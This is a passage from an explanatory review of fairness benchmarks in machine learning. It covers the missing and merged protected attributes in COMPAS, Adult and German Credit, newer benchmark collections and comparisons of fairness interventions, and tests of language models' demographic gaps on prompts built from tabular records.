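The COMPAS figures come from *Demo*, a worked example for the open-source fairness library Responsibly. *Demo* uses the smaller of the two usual COMPAS extracts. The age figures for German Credit and Adult come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, and the remaining figures are row counts.

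The two American datasets categorize race differently. COMPAS treats "Hispanic" as a race, but Adult's race column has no such category, so a Mexican American may appear there as white. Adult's native-country column identifies people born in Mexico but not their American-born children. The US government classifies people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so they cannot be told apart from other white people. According to *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), federal rules did not let people name more than one race until 1997, so people of mixed heritage had to choose one.

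### Which protected attributes are missing

Simson and colleagues compiled a list of 21 protected attributes from six human rights documents, American lending law and European employment law. They sorted the attributes into seven groups and warned that the list is incomplete.

| Attributes on the legal list | German Credit | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, gender, sexual orientation | None usable | Sex | Sex |
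| Race, colour, ethnic origin, national origin, language, national minority | Foreign-worker status only | Race, native country | Race |
| Social origin, property, receipt of public assistance | Property and savings, as inputs | Capital gains and losses, as inputs; income is the target label | None |
| Religion, political opinion, other opinion | None | None | None |
| Birth, familial status, marital status | Dependants; marital status, combined with sex | Marital status, family role | None |
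| Disability, genetic features | None | None | None |
| Age | Age | Age | Age |

The gaps are typical of the field. Simson and colleagues examined 36 tabular datasets used in 142 publications up to 2021. None of them records religion, belief or opinion. Three record disability or health, but no experiment uses those columns as protected attributes.

Availability explains only part of this pattern. *Unveiling the blindspots* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that race is available in 17 of the datasets and age in 21. Yet of the 233 experiments with enough information to tell, researchers treated race as protected in 167 and age in only 33. A smaller check of papers from 2023 found isolated experiments on sexual orientation, property and disability, but still none on religion.

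Wealth and poverty are the clearest case of information that researchers have but don't use to test for fairness. German Credit records a borrower's savings, housing and most valuable property, and models use them to predict repayment. In Adult, income is the target label, so models are meant to separate richer people from poorer ones. Simson and colleagues suggest that researchers neglect wealth partly because people often see it as a reward for merit.

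A lender has a good reason to look at savings, so this omission is easier to defend in credit than elsewhere. But American lending law protects people who receive public assistance, and none of the three datasets identifies them. A bank that tested its model on German Credit could not find out whether the model refused these people unfairly.

Religion and disability are harder to add. Religion is missing from both the US census and the records that American mortgage lenders must disclose. Simson and colleagues argue against relying on tests by race to cover religion, even though many congregations are racially homogeneous. They say that religious and ethnic discrimination can compound each other, and that racial categories serve Muslims of Middle Eastern origin badly. A single yes-or-no column for disability would also be crude, because it would group wheelchair users with people who have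 speech disorders.

The recorded categories also reflect where the data come from. Of the datasets that cover a single continent, 21 come from North America, five from Europe, two from Asia and two from South America. Caste is a major social division in India, but none of the three benchmarks records it, and the nearest entries on the legal list are social origin and birth. Simson and colleagues warn that methods from this literature may not transfer to neglected regions, citing work by Sambasivan and colleagues on fairness in India. The problem also affects Europe, where data on race are rarely available, so a method that needs a race column could not be used on most German records.

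### How researchers reduce the groups to two

Simson and colleagues examined 69 publications that used COMPAS and could reconstruct how 59 of them treated the dataset's six racial categories. One publication kept all six, 38 discarded some and 20 merged some. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. Only the publication that kept all six had separate groups for Asian and Native American defendants.

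*Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* (2022) uses sex as its protected attribute partly because some of the methods it tests accept only two groups. The paper also describes sex as the only protected attribute its three datasets share, although one of them is German Credit, whose column for sex is unusable.

Some groups are also left out because their samples are small. In *Ethical Adversaries*, Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020) kept only Black and white defendants because the other groups had so few people; only 31 defendants were Asian, for example. They acknowledge that this excludes minorities from many studies, and that researchers would need more data to learn whether the same fairness interventions work for these groups.

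Dropping and merging give different results, even when nobody's score changes. The table compares the share of each group with a medium or high COMPAS score, using the counts from Responsibly.

| How the researcher forms two groups | People | Medium or high score | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, dropping everyone else | 3,175 and 2,103 | 57.6% and 33.1% | 24.5 points |
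| Black and everyone else | 3,175 and 2,997 | 57.6% and 30.8% | 26.8 points |
| Non-white and white | 4,069 and 2,103 | 50.5% and 33.1% | 17.4 points |

The last gap is the smallest because the "non-white" group combines people with very different scores. Only 28% of Hispanic defendants, 23% of Asian defendants and 20% of those recorded as "other" had a medium or high score, which lowers the group's average. Eight of the 11 Native American defendants had such a score. Reporting only the 17.4-point gap would understate the difference between Black and white defendants and leave out how the other groups scored.

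Researchers merge groups in other datasets too. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* reduces race in Adult to white and non-white, following earlier papers. It also separates people aged 25 to 60 from everyone younger or older. This puts a 20-year-old student and a 70-year-old worker in the same group, although an employer might reject the student for inexperience and the worker for being close to retirement. In 2025, *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* still divided people in a dataset on law students into white and non-white.

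These choices can change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues took Bank Marketing, a dataset on a Portuguese bank's customers, prepared it in seven ways that earlier papers had used, and tested 13 models on each version. The versions differed in the file used, the attribute treated as protected and how people were grouped. Rankings of the models by a standard measure of predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings by equalized odds gap had an average correlation of only 0.04, so the ranking in one version barely predicted the ranking in another.

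### How quickly combined groups empty

Testing one attribute at a time can miss disparities between combinations of attributes. In a hypothetical court with 100 defendants in each of four groups, a tool flags 60 Black women, 20 Black men, 20 white women and 60 white men. It flags 40% of women, 40% of men, 40% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants, so demographic parity holds for both sex and race. But it flags Black women three times as often as white women.

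Testing for such patterns requires enough people in every combination of race, sex and age, and COMPAS has too few in some. Of its 6,172 defendants, 31 are Asian, and only two of those are women, so the dataset has at most two Asian women over 45 and possibly none. If a researcher puts a random 30% of the defendants in the test set, there is about a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that both women end up in the training data, leaving no Asian women of any age in the test set.

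The extract has six races, two sexes and three age bands, which make 36 combinations. At least two are empty, because there are only two Asian women and two Native American women, and neither pair can fill three age bands. Error rates require larger groups, because each rate uses only some of a group's members. A false positive rate covers only people with no new arrest, so the rate for Native Americans would be based on six of the 11, before any division by sex or age.

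Even a larger dataset can include few people from some subgroups. The standard training file of Adult has 32,561 people, but only 119 are women in the "American Indian or Eskimo" category, and only 12 of those earn more than $50,000. Changing the prediction for one of these 12 would move the subgroup's true positive rate by about 8 percentage points.

### Is race a fixed fact about a person?

Adding more people to the datasets would not settle what the race column means. Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed personal attribute, when it is a social classification that depends on who classifies whom, and why. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) make the same point using American legal history. In 1922, the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not "Caucasian". A year later,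 it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white.

Hanna and colleagues distinguish several things a race column might record, including the box a person ticks on a form, the race other people see, the race a person believes others see, and physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and each suits a different question. The race others see matters most for discrimination by police or employers, whereas self-classification is more useful for tracking changes in the population. They cite a study that used five measures of race to predict inequality in the United States and got different results with each.

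The race categories in COMPAS come from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, but nobody seems to know how the county assigned them. Jeff Larson of ProPublica told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know. Police forces elsewhere variously use a person's own answer, state records or an officer's impression, and a person's recorded race can differ between records. Adult's race column comes from a household survey, so "Black" may not mean quite the same thing in the two datasets.

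Research that Hanna and colleagues cite suggests that the race people report can change after an arrest or imprisonment. If Broward County relied on defendants' own answers, the race column in COMPAS could partly depend on past contact with the police, which also helps to predict the target label, but there is no way to check this from the dataset.

The criticism also applies to the fairness measures. Demographic parity treats the groups as interchangeable, so a 10-point gap against white people counts the same as a 10-point gap against Black people. Hanna and colleagues object that this ignores the hierarchy between the groups and its history. The symmetry is useful for a mathematical definition, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone which gap continues an old injustice.

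ProPublica's finding still holds, but the difference in false positive rates is between people whom a sheriff's office recorded as Black and people whom it recorded as white. If officers recorded what they saw, this may even be the best comparison for studying how the justice system treats people.

The critics disagree about the remedy. Benthall and Haynes argue that a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality unnoticed, but that using racial categories helps to entrench them. They propose that a program first look for segregation in where people live and whom they know, and that designers then use the segregated groups, instead of official races, in fairness interventions. Nobody could try this on the usual files for German Credit, Adult or COMPAS, which contain no home addresses or social ties.

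Hanna and colleagues doubt that the proposal would work. People act on race as it exists, so a substitute would leave the problem unaddressed. Groups based on segregated neighbourhoods may suit studies of housing but not of courts or schools, and users would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway. Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories, explain how they were assigned, and collect more than one measure where possible.

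They also recommend studying racist practices directly, which doesn't always require a race column. They cite a review of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine, the systems had used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This is reason for serious concern about the systems, even without comparing error rates.

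Few fairness papers describe how they handled protected attributes, and even fewer justify their choices, according to Simson and colleagues, who cite an analysis by Abdu and colleagues.

### Reasons against recording more

Researchers who drop small groups have a sound statistical concern. In COMPAS, 8 of 11 Native Americans (73%) received medium or high scores, the highest share of any race, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 94%. The true share could be well above or well below that of Black defendants, so it would be irresponsible to report bias against Native Americans on this evidence.

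The uncertainty is a reason to avoid drawing conclusions about the group, but not a reason for deleting the group from the data. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting small groups with measures of uncertainty to show readers what remains unknown. A paper that deletes these groups may give the impression that its method is fair "by race" in general. Collecting larger random samples would be expensive. A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 96 people from a group, and Native Americans are such a small share of the COMPAS extract that a random sample would need about 54,000 defendants to include that many. Deliberately sampling more people from small groups would cost far less.

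Law also restricts which identities a dataset can record. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows organizations to use data on race, religion, health or sexuality only under strict conditions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias, with safeguards. In the United States, disability law limits what employers may ask about disabilities. Privacy law can help explain why a dataset has no column for religion, but not why researchers keep only two of the six racial categories they already have.

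Andrus and Villeneuve of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, add in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that companies have their own reasons to avoid collecting demographic data. Customers may find the questions suspicious, and a company that discovers discrimination without a plan to fix it may increase its legal liability. Many organizations therefore guess people's demographics instead of asking. A common American method estimates race from name and postal code. It uses broad census categories, so it cannot separate, for example, Pacific Islanders from other people in the combined Asian category.

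Their more serious objection is that collecting the data can itself hurt people. Records of country of birth and language can help a government identify people for deportation. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. Organizations also find new uses for old data. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to predict reoffending and guide prisoners' rehabilitation, then used it in March 2020 to help decide whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic.

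More detailed identity categories would make a fairness test more informative, but they would also make people easier to identify. ProPublica's public COMPAS file includes defendants' names and dates of birth, so a column for religion or mental illness would have exposed that information about named people. Removing the names would help, but least for members of small groups. Anyone who knew one of the two Asian women in the extract could probably find her row from her race, sex and age.

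Andrus and Villeneuve want organizations that collect such data to state a specific and limited purpose, check later whether people still consent, and give the affected groups a say in what to collect. They add that interviews and other small studies can reveal unequal treatment without a large database of identities. Simson and colleagues suggest asking people to donate their data for research, and building partly artificial datasets that do not reveal anyone's private information. These approaches could cover religion or disability, which the three benchmarks cannot, but they would not offer the quick download or the two neat groups that made the benchmarks popular.

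## Do results on these datasets hold on other data?

Results on these datasets often do not hold on other data. A fairness intervention that narrows a gap in one dataset may have no effect in another, and the ranking of methods can change with the state the data come from, the test split or how the data are prepared. Mathematical results about the fairness measures apply much more widely, because they depend on stated assumptions rather than on the particular people in a dataset.

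### The same prediction in 50 states

Ding and colleagues built the Folktables collection to succeed Adult, using data from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and they must answer it by law. The collection has five prediction tasks, shown here with national data from 2018.

| Task: predict whether a person | People | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of gradient boosted trees |
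|---|---|---|---|
| has an income above $50,000 | 1,599,229 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| has public health insurance (under 65, income below $30,000) | 1,127,446 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| lived at the same address a year earlier (aged 18 to 35) | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| has a job (aged 16 to 90) | 2,320,013 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| commutes for more than 20 minutes | 1,428,642 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Researchers can load each task for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, which makes 255 datasets per task. This lets them change the place or the year while keeping the questions the same.

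Ding and colleagues first trained a separate income model in each state and applied the three interventions they had tried on Adult, aiming for demographic parity between Black and white people. The re-encoding method reduced the gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others.

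"Retiring Adult" then trained models in one state and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall, and a model adjusted to reach parity in its own state could lose it elsewhere. For example, suppose a threshold of 0.5 for white workers and 0.4 for Black workers gives 35% of each group a "yes" in one state. In another state, more of the Black workers have degrees and office jobs, so the same thresholds give a "yes" to 45% of them but still only 35% of white workers.

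Results changed less over time than from place to place. Models trained on national data from 2014 were slightly less accurate on data from 2018, but their demographic parity gaps hardly changed, with or without a fairness intervention. However, the economy grew steadily over those four years, so this was a mild test and is weak evidence about whether results on a benchmark from 1994 or 1973 still hold.

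Developers also have to decide whether to intervene nationally or state by state. Separate thresholds brought the national gap close to zero either way, but accuracy was 80.2% when they were set state by state and 79.2% when they were set nationally. The re-encoding method did poorly either way. Applied nationally, it lowered the gap only from 17.7 points to 16.6 and reduced accuracy by 3 points.

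More data did not help by itself. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 points in the reconstructed Adult and 14.8 points in the 2018 income task, which has 32 times as many people. (The $50,000 line sits at a different point among 2018 incomes, so the comparison mixes the effects of size, date and task.)

### Does any intervention win everywhere?

Even before Folktables existed, researchers had reason to doubt comparisons based on a single train-test split. In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested several methods on Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data and the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters. They randomly split each dataset ten times, using two-thirds of the rows for training and the rest for testing. Fairness results varied surprisingly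 between splits, even with the same dataset and method, and no method was consistently best. Results from one split may therefore reflect luck, but a study of these five datasets could not show what happens on less familiar data.

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) used many more datasets in *Bias Begins with Data*. Their collection, FairGround, has 44 tabular datasets and software that prepares them all in a uniform way. They combined each dataset with the protected attributes it records, singly or in pairs, which gave 136 combinations. For each combination, they trained an ordinary logistic regression as a baseline and applied seven fairness interventions, then repeated everything with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models (136 × 8 × 5).

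Many interventions had almost no effect, changing the measure in question by 0.01 or less. Where fairness improved, accuracy often fell. The re-encoding method tended to rank well, as did adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the first model's predictions and penalizes the first model when the guess is right. But their rankings varied widely between datasets, and neither was best on every dataset. The re-encoding method sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

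FairGround also tested seven interventions on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and three of them never came first on either equalized odds or demographic parity. But across all 44 datasets, each of those three had the smallest equalized odds gap at least once. This is weak evidence that the three are good methods, since almost any method will come first somewhere by chance, though it is a reason not to discard a method just because it lost on the usual benchmarks.

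To find out what separates the successes from the failures, Simson and colleagues trained further models to predict each intervention's results from statistical properties of the dataset. For equalized odds, the property that mattered across all the methods was how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. This is plausible because a model can use those columns to treat groups differently, and an intervention can then remove that difference. Adult's column for family role, for example, includes "husband" and "wife", so a model can treat the sexes differently even without the column for sex. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. Adversarial debiasing depended more on the format of the data, such as the share of yes-or-no columns.

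The analysis ranks these properties by how useful they are for prediction, so it does not show that they cause an intervention to work. A bank can still calculate both properties on its own records before it relies on a published result. A study whose data resemble the bank's in these respects deserves more weight than one whose data are similar only in that they concern loans.

### A simpler verdict from larger data

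Cruz and Hardt (2023) concluded in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that the old method of setting a separate threshold for each group is enough, which seems to contradict FairGround. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on the five Folktables tasks, with some on other data, including an American survey of medical spending. For each Folktables task, they used four ordinary kinds of model, both alone and paired with each of five interventions where the software allowed it. This gave 20 combinations, and they trained 50 versions of each.

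The study was designed to correct two faults in earlier comparisons. First, a new intervention may look better only because its underlying model predicts better. Second, researchers usually set thresholds to close the gap completely, then compare the result with a method that leaves some of the gap open and so loses less accuracy.

They correct the first fault by "unprocessing" a model trained with a fairness constraint, which means choosing the thresholds for each group that maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then take the model with the best scores and reset its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes, so that they can compare it with each rival at the same gap. With its thresholds adjusted, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 models on every Folktables task.

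The result agrees with a theorem that Hardt, Price and Srebro proved in 2016. If a model's scores are close to the best possible from the data, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to equalize error rates. This is probably why the two studies differ. Cruz and Hardt had hundreds of thousands of rows and well-tuned models, so their scores were probably near that limit. The FairGround experiments applied thresholds to logistic regression, included many small datasets, and did not compare methods at equal gaps.

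A lender with millions of records and a strong model has better reason to follow Cruz and Hardt than one with 1,000 records. Their finding covers equalized odds in tabular data, and they leave open whether anyone should equalize error rates.

### How preparation changes the winner

Even on a single dataset, the fairness ranking of models can change with how researchers prepare the data. In their 2024 study of data practices, Simson and colleagues ranked 13 models on seven preparations of Bank Marketing, a dataset of telephone calls selling savings deposits, where the task is to predict whether the customer bought one. The order largely held for predictive performance but not for fairness. The preparations came from nine published papers, which treated age, job or marital status as protected and divided age into two groups in three different ways.

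The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits and measured performance with F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are right with the share of actual buyers the model finds. A rank correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order under two preparations, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The mean correlation between preparations was 0.747 for F1 and 0.04 for the equalized odds gap. In one pair, the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second-least fair under the other.

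Some of this instability is to be expected, because some of the preparations compare different groups, and a model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike. The models also differed less in fairness than in performance, with an average spread of 0.10 in the equalized odds gap and 0.20 in F1, which may have made the fairness ranking easier to change. But all seven preparations came from papers that reported testing on "Bank". The rankings were also unstable when Simson and colleagues repeated the test with the fairness methods from Friedler's study.

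Readers often cannot tell which prepared version of a dataset a study used. Across 262 experiments on many datasets, half lacked a clear statement of which columns the model used, and only 39% of all dataset uses came with analysis code.

### When do separate thresholds help?

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) tests whether the size of the original gap predicts whether post-processing succeeds. It applies Fairlearn's tool for setting group thresholds in eight evaluations, using data that include COMPAS, Folktables and records on law students, consumer loans and farm loans. Two evaluations use the same law school data, leaving seven independent sources. Each evaluation covers two or three models, for a total of 21 tests of demographic parity.

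| Gap before the intervention | Tests | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 5 and 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The five failures in the top row came from problems with measurement. Narla defined the gap as the distance between the most and least favoured groups, however few people those groups contained. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a decision about one person could determine the result for the whole dataset. When only groups of at least 30 people were counted, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 tests. The last failure, a model of student grades, disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on records that had not been used to train the model.

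The bottom row is less secure because it rests on four tests from two loan datasets, and a gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink. In one of the three "worsened" cases, the gap went from 1.8 points to 1.9. The farm loans are stronger evidence of worsening, with one gap rising from 0.9 points to 3.1.

The consumer loans show that a good fairness score can accompany a bad result. Before the intervention, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%. The true rate was 20%. A lender following these predictions would have reached parity by refusing far more people of every income. The tool had also switched to a different definition of accuracy, so the fairness constraint may not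 have caused the whole change.

### What the newer collections still lack

FairGround counts each version of a dataset separately, so its 44 datasets come from only about 22 sources. Ten are versions of Folktables, three are versions of COMPAS, and three contain simulated people. Nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, and all four from Germany are versions of German Credit. Kenfack and colleagues also draw their 120 Folktables tasks from a single survey, and they mostly report averages, which cannot show the differences between places that Ding and colleagues found.

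Few European datasets could serve as alternatives. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for tabular data about people that included an outcome good or bad for them. Of the 22 they found, 14 came from the United States and three from Europe, and only two of the European ones dated from this century.

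According to *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), researchers use 60,420 of the 189,725 records in the 2001 Dutch census to predict whether someone has a prestigious occupation. Legast and colleagues ruled this dataset out because access requires approval. That left Student Performance, which covers pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools and has 649 rows in its larger version. It is a poor test of sex discrimination because an ordinary model already shows almost no gap between the sexes on the most common fairness measures. The gap by age is larger, but most pupils aged 18 or over are still at school because they failed earlier courses, and a school might reasonably consider those failures when predicting exam results.

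Legast and colleagues then ran one intervention, at increasing strength, on three datasets. It narrowed the gaps on Adult. On COMPAS, it first widened them and narrowed them again only at high strength, when accuracy dropped sharply. For the Portuguese pupils, grouped by sex, the ordinary model's approval rates and true positive rates were already nearly equal, and the intervention never made them more equal.

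The census tasks also share Adult's oldest weakness, which is that their predictions aren't tied to a real decision. Nobody grants or refuses anything because a model predicts a commute of more than 20 minutes. The insurance task is closer to a real use, since an agency might use such predictions to find people without cover, but its label records who has public insurance, not who needs it. A good average over many census tasks is therefore only evidence of how a method behaves on census data. FairGround does include some records of official decisions, such as police stops in New York.

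### Claims that depend less on the dataset

Some results don't depend on any dataset. Chouldechova's proof that fairness measures can conflict, for instance, holds regardless of the data ProPublica published. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) extends this kind of result to how much the measures conflict.

They assume that a score is calibrated overall, so that of all the people with a score of 0.7, whatever their group, 70% have the outcome. Two kinds of unfairness can remain. People with the same score may have the outcome at different rates in each group, and people with the same outcome may receive different average scores in each group. Call the first total *C*, for miscalibration within groups, and the second *B*, for imbalance between groups. Then

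*B* + *C* = MSE × [Pr(*A* = *b* | *Y* = 1) − Pr(*A* = *b* | *Y* = 0)]

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (*Y* − *R*)². The bracket compares the share of blue people among those who have the outcome with their share among those who don't. The weight of each difference in *B* or *C* is the share of all people who have that outcome or score, multiplied by the blue share and the green share among them.

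The proof splits the covariance of outcome and group, a measure of how much the two vary together, in two steps. The first step splits it into *C*, the part that the score does not explain, and the covariance of score and group. The second step splits the covariance of score and group into *B* and a remainder equal to *k* times the original covariance, where *k* is the difference in average score between people with and without the outcome. So *B* + *C* is the original covariance times (1 − *k*). For a calibrated score, 1 − *k* equals the MSE divided by the variance of *Y*, which gives the formula.

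At the invented bank from the start, 60 of 100 blue applicants and 40 of 100 green applicants would repay, so the term in brackets is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

| Scores | MSE | Total unfairness | Miscalibration, *C* | Imbalance, *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for green | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 1.0 for 50 blue and 25 green applicants, all of whom repay; 0.2 for the rest | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 |

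The second row has none of the first row's miscalibration, but its imbalance is higher by nearly the same amount. Only the third set of scores, which predicts much better, reduces the total. An intervention that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only replace one kind of unfairness with the other, and one that lowers accuracy increases the total.

Elzayn and Goldin also ran experiments on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They gave models more and more columns to learn from, and as the error shrank, the measured total fell along the predicted line. The datasets only illustrate the formula, which follows from its assumptions. If the points had missed the line, the estimates or the code would probably have been wrong.

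The formula covers only two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. Its terms can be positive or negative, so a large imbalance against blue people can cancel a large miscalibration against green people and leave a small total. A model calibrated in one state may not be calibrated in another, so a bank would have to check calibration on its own customers before applying the formula. The formula can also be computed for any two-valued column, even the "sex" column in German Credit, which mixes women with single men.

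## What do these datasets tell us about language models?

Tests on these datasets show that a language model's answers about a written record can change when the record mentions a different sex or race. The size of the difference depends so heavily on the prompt that no single score describes the model. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions about loans or arrests without being trained on tables of such records, so researchers can give it the same tests as a credit model by writing the rows out in words.

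### From a table row to a fairness score

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad test of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, includes an example from Adult. The prompt describes "a person in 1996" by listing all 14 attributes by name. She is a white, never-married woman of 19, born in the United States, and the child of the householder. She is a high-school graduate, which the prompt also records as education level 9. She works 24 hours a week in the private sector, in the occupation category "other-service", and has no capital gains or losses and a final weight of 192773. The model has to predict whether she earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers repeat this for every row in the test set, record "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and apply the usual fairness formulas to the predictions.

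Writing out a row as text requires choices about what to include and how to describe it. In Adult, the year 1996 is when UCI received the data, two years after the survey. "Final weight" is the survey weight, which a model could misinterpret without the documentation. Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, used only ten of Adult's attributes, leaving out the weight, the education code, race and native country.

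Researchers also choose how many labelled examples to give the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and the record. A few-shot prompt also includes some other rows with their correct labels. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model on thousands of rows before the test.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did

*DecodingTrust* used test sets of 200 rows and controlled the difference in base rates between the groups. The table shows zero-shot results when the base rates were equal, so a perfect model would have no gap. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

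| Gap on Adult, in percentage points | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, demographic parity | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-4, demographic parity | 21 | 16 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5, equalized odds | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-4, equalized odds | 26 | 28 | 20 |

With about 100 people of each sex, a demographic parity gap has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The gaps by sex are probably real, but the 4-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weak evidence that the newer model was less fair.

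In the most unbalanced test set, every man earned more than $50,000 and no woman did. GPT-3.5's demographic parity gap rose to 46 points and its accuracy to 73%. *DecodingTrust* interprets this as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but in this test set accuracy rises with the gap by definition. If a model predicts that a share *m* of the men and a share *w* of the women earn more than $50,000, the gap is *m* − *w*. With equal numbers of each sex, accuracy is (*m* + 1 − *w*)/2, which equals (1 + gap)/2. A gap of 46 points therefore gives an accuracy of 73%, and a perfectly accurate model would have a gap of 100 points.

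The few-shot experiment is more informative. *DecodingTrust* put 32 solved examples in the prompt and tested the models on rows with equal base rates. When the examples also had equal base rates, GPT-4's demographic parity gap was 10 points. When every man in the examples was a high earner and no woman was, it was 28 points. The same change raised GPT-3.5's gap from 3 points to 12. (*DecodingTrust* also reports that 16 balanced examples cut GPT-3.5's gap from 46 points to 25. The first figure seems to come from the most unbalanced test set and the second from a milder one, where the gap without examples was 31.)

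Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on all three datasets without giving it examples. They then removed the protected attribute from the Adult and COMPAS prompts and tested the model again.

| Gap, in percentage points | Favourable predictions | True positive rates | Favourable predictions, attribute removed | True positive rates, attribute removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women and men | 40 | 48 | 29 | 27 |
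| COMPAS, Black defendants and everyone else | 42 | 33 | 24 | 16 |
| German Credit, "women" and "men" | Near 0 | Near 0 | – | – |

The fall in the gaps on Adult and COMPAS is the best evidence here about the model itself. The records were otherwise the same, and the prompt contained no examples from which GPT-3.5 could learn that men earn more, so it must have learned that association in training. It could still infer some people's sex from the relationship column.

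The COMPAS prompt also included a "risk" column, apparently the tool's own rating, so GPT-3.5 may have partly repeated the COMPAS score. However, GPT-3.5's 42-point gap was larger than the tool's gap of about 27 points between the same groups.

GPT-3.5 scored well on fairness in German Credit because it called nearly everyone a good credit risk, which left almost no gap between groups. It was right only about half the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the dataset's vague column names made the task too hard. Even if GPT-3.5 had been more accurate, the column for sex could not have supported a conclusion about women.

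### Newer models against older methods

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (April 2026) compared language models with traditional fairness interventions on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset on credit card defaults. They applied eight interventions to four ordinary kinds of model, such as logistic regression, and tried eight ways of choosing or altering 16 examples in a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the traditional methods produced gaps between groups that were 48% to 60% smaller on average than the prompting methods did, depending on the measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms.

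They then tested four stronger language models on Adult. The table gives results by sex.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, no intervention | 84.9% | 18 points | 10 points |
| Ordinary models, average of eight interventions | 83.4% | 11 points | 9 points |
| GPT-5, no examples | 83.3% | 26 points | 32 points |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking, no examples | 82.4% | 25 points | 29 points |
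| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no examples | 77.7% | 29 points | 14 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no examples | 75.0% | 45 points | 49 points |
| GPT-5, 16 selected examples | 82.7% | 16 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 87.1% | 17 points | 6 points |

A rule that predicts nobody earns more than $50,000 would be right for about 75% of the people in Adult. DeepSeek's model was no more accurate than that rule, and it had a gap of 45 points, while the rule would have had none. GPT-5 was almost as accurate as the ordinary models but missed far more high-earning women than high-earning men.

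The last two rows make the verdict less clear. GPT-5's gaps were slightly smaller than those of ordinary models without an intervention when its prompt included 16 examples chosen by a search procedure, all of them high-earning women. The averages that Li and colleagues emphasize also include prompts with deliberately wrong labels. In the test by race, those labels cut GPT-5's accuracy to 54%, so the averages understate what a careful user could achieve.

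Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was more accurate on Adult than any traditional method in the study. But fine-tuning had no statistically significant advantage in fairness across the six tests, and each run took about an hour and cost about $8. The comparison left out gradient boosted trees, which reached 86.4% accuracy in Ding and colleagues' work on the reconstructed data. For an organization that already has a labelled table, these results give little reason to replace a traditional model with a language model. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

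### One model, many gaps

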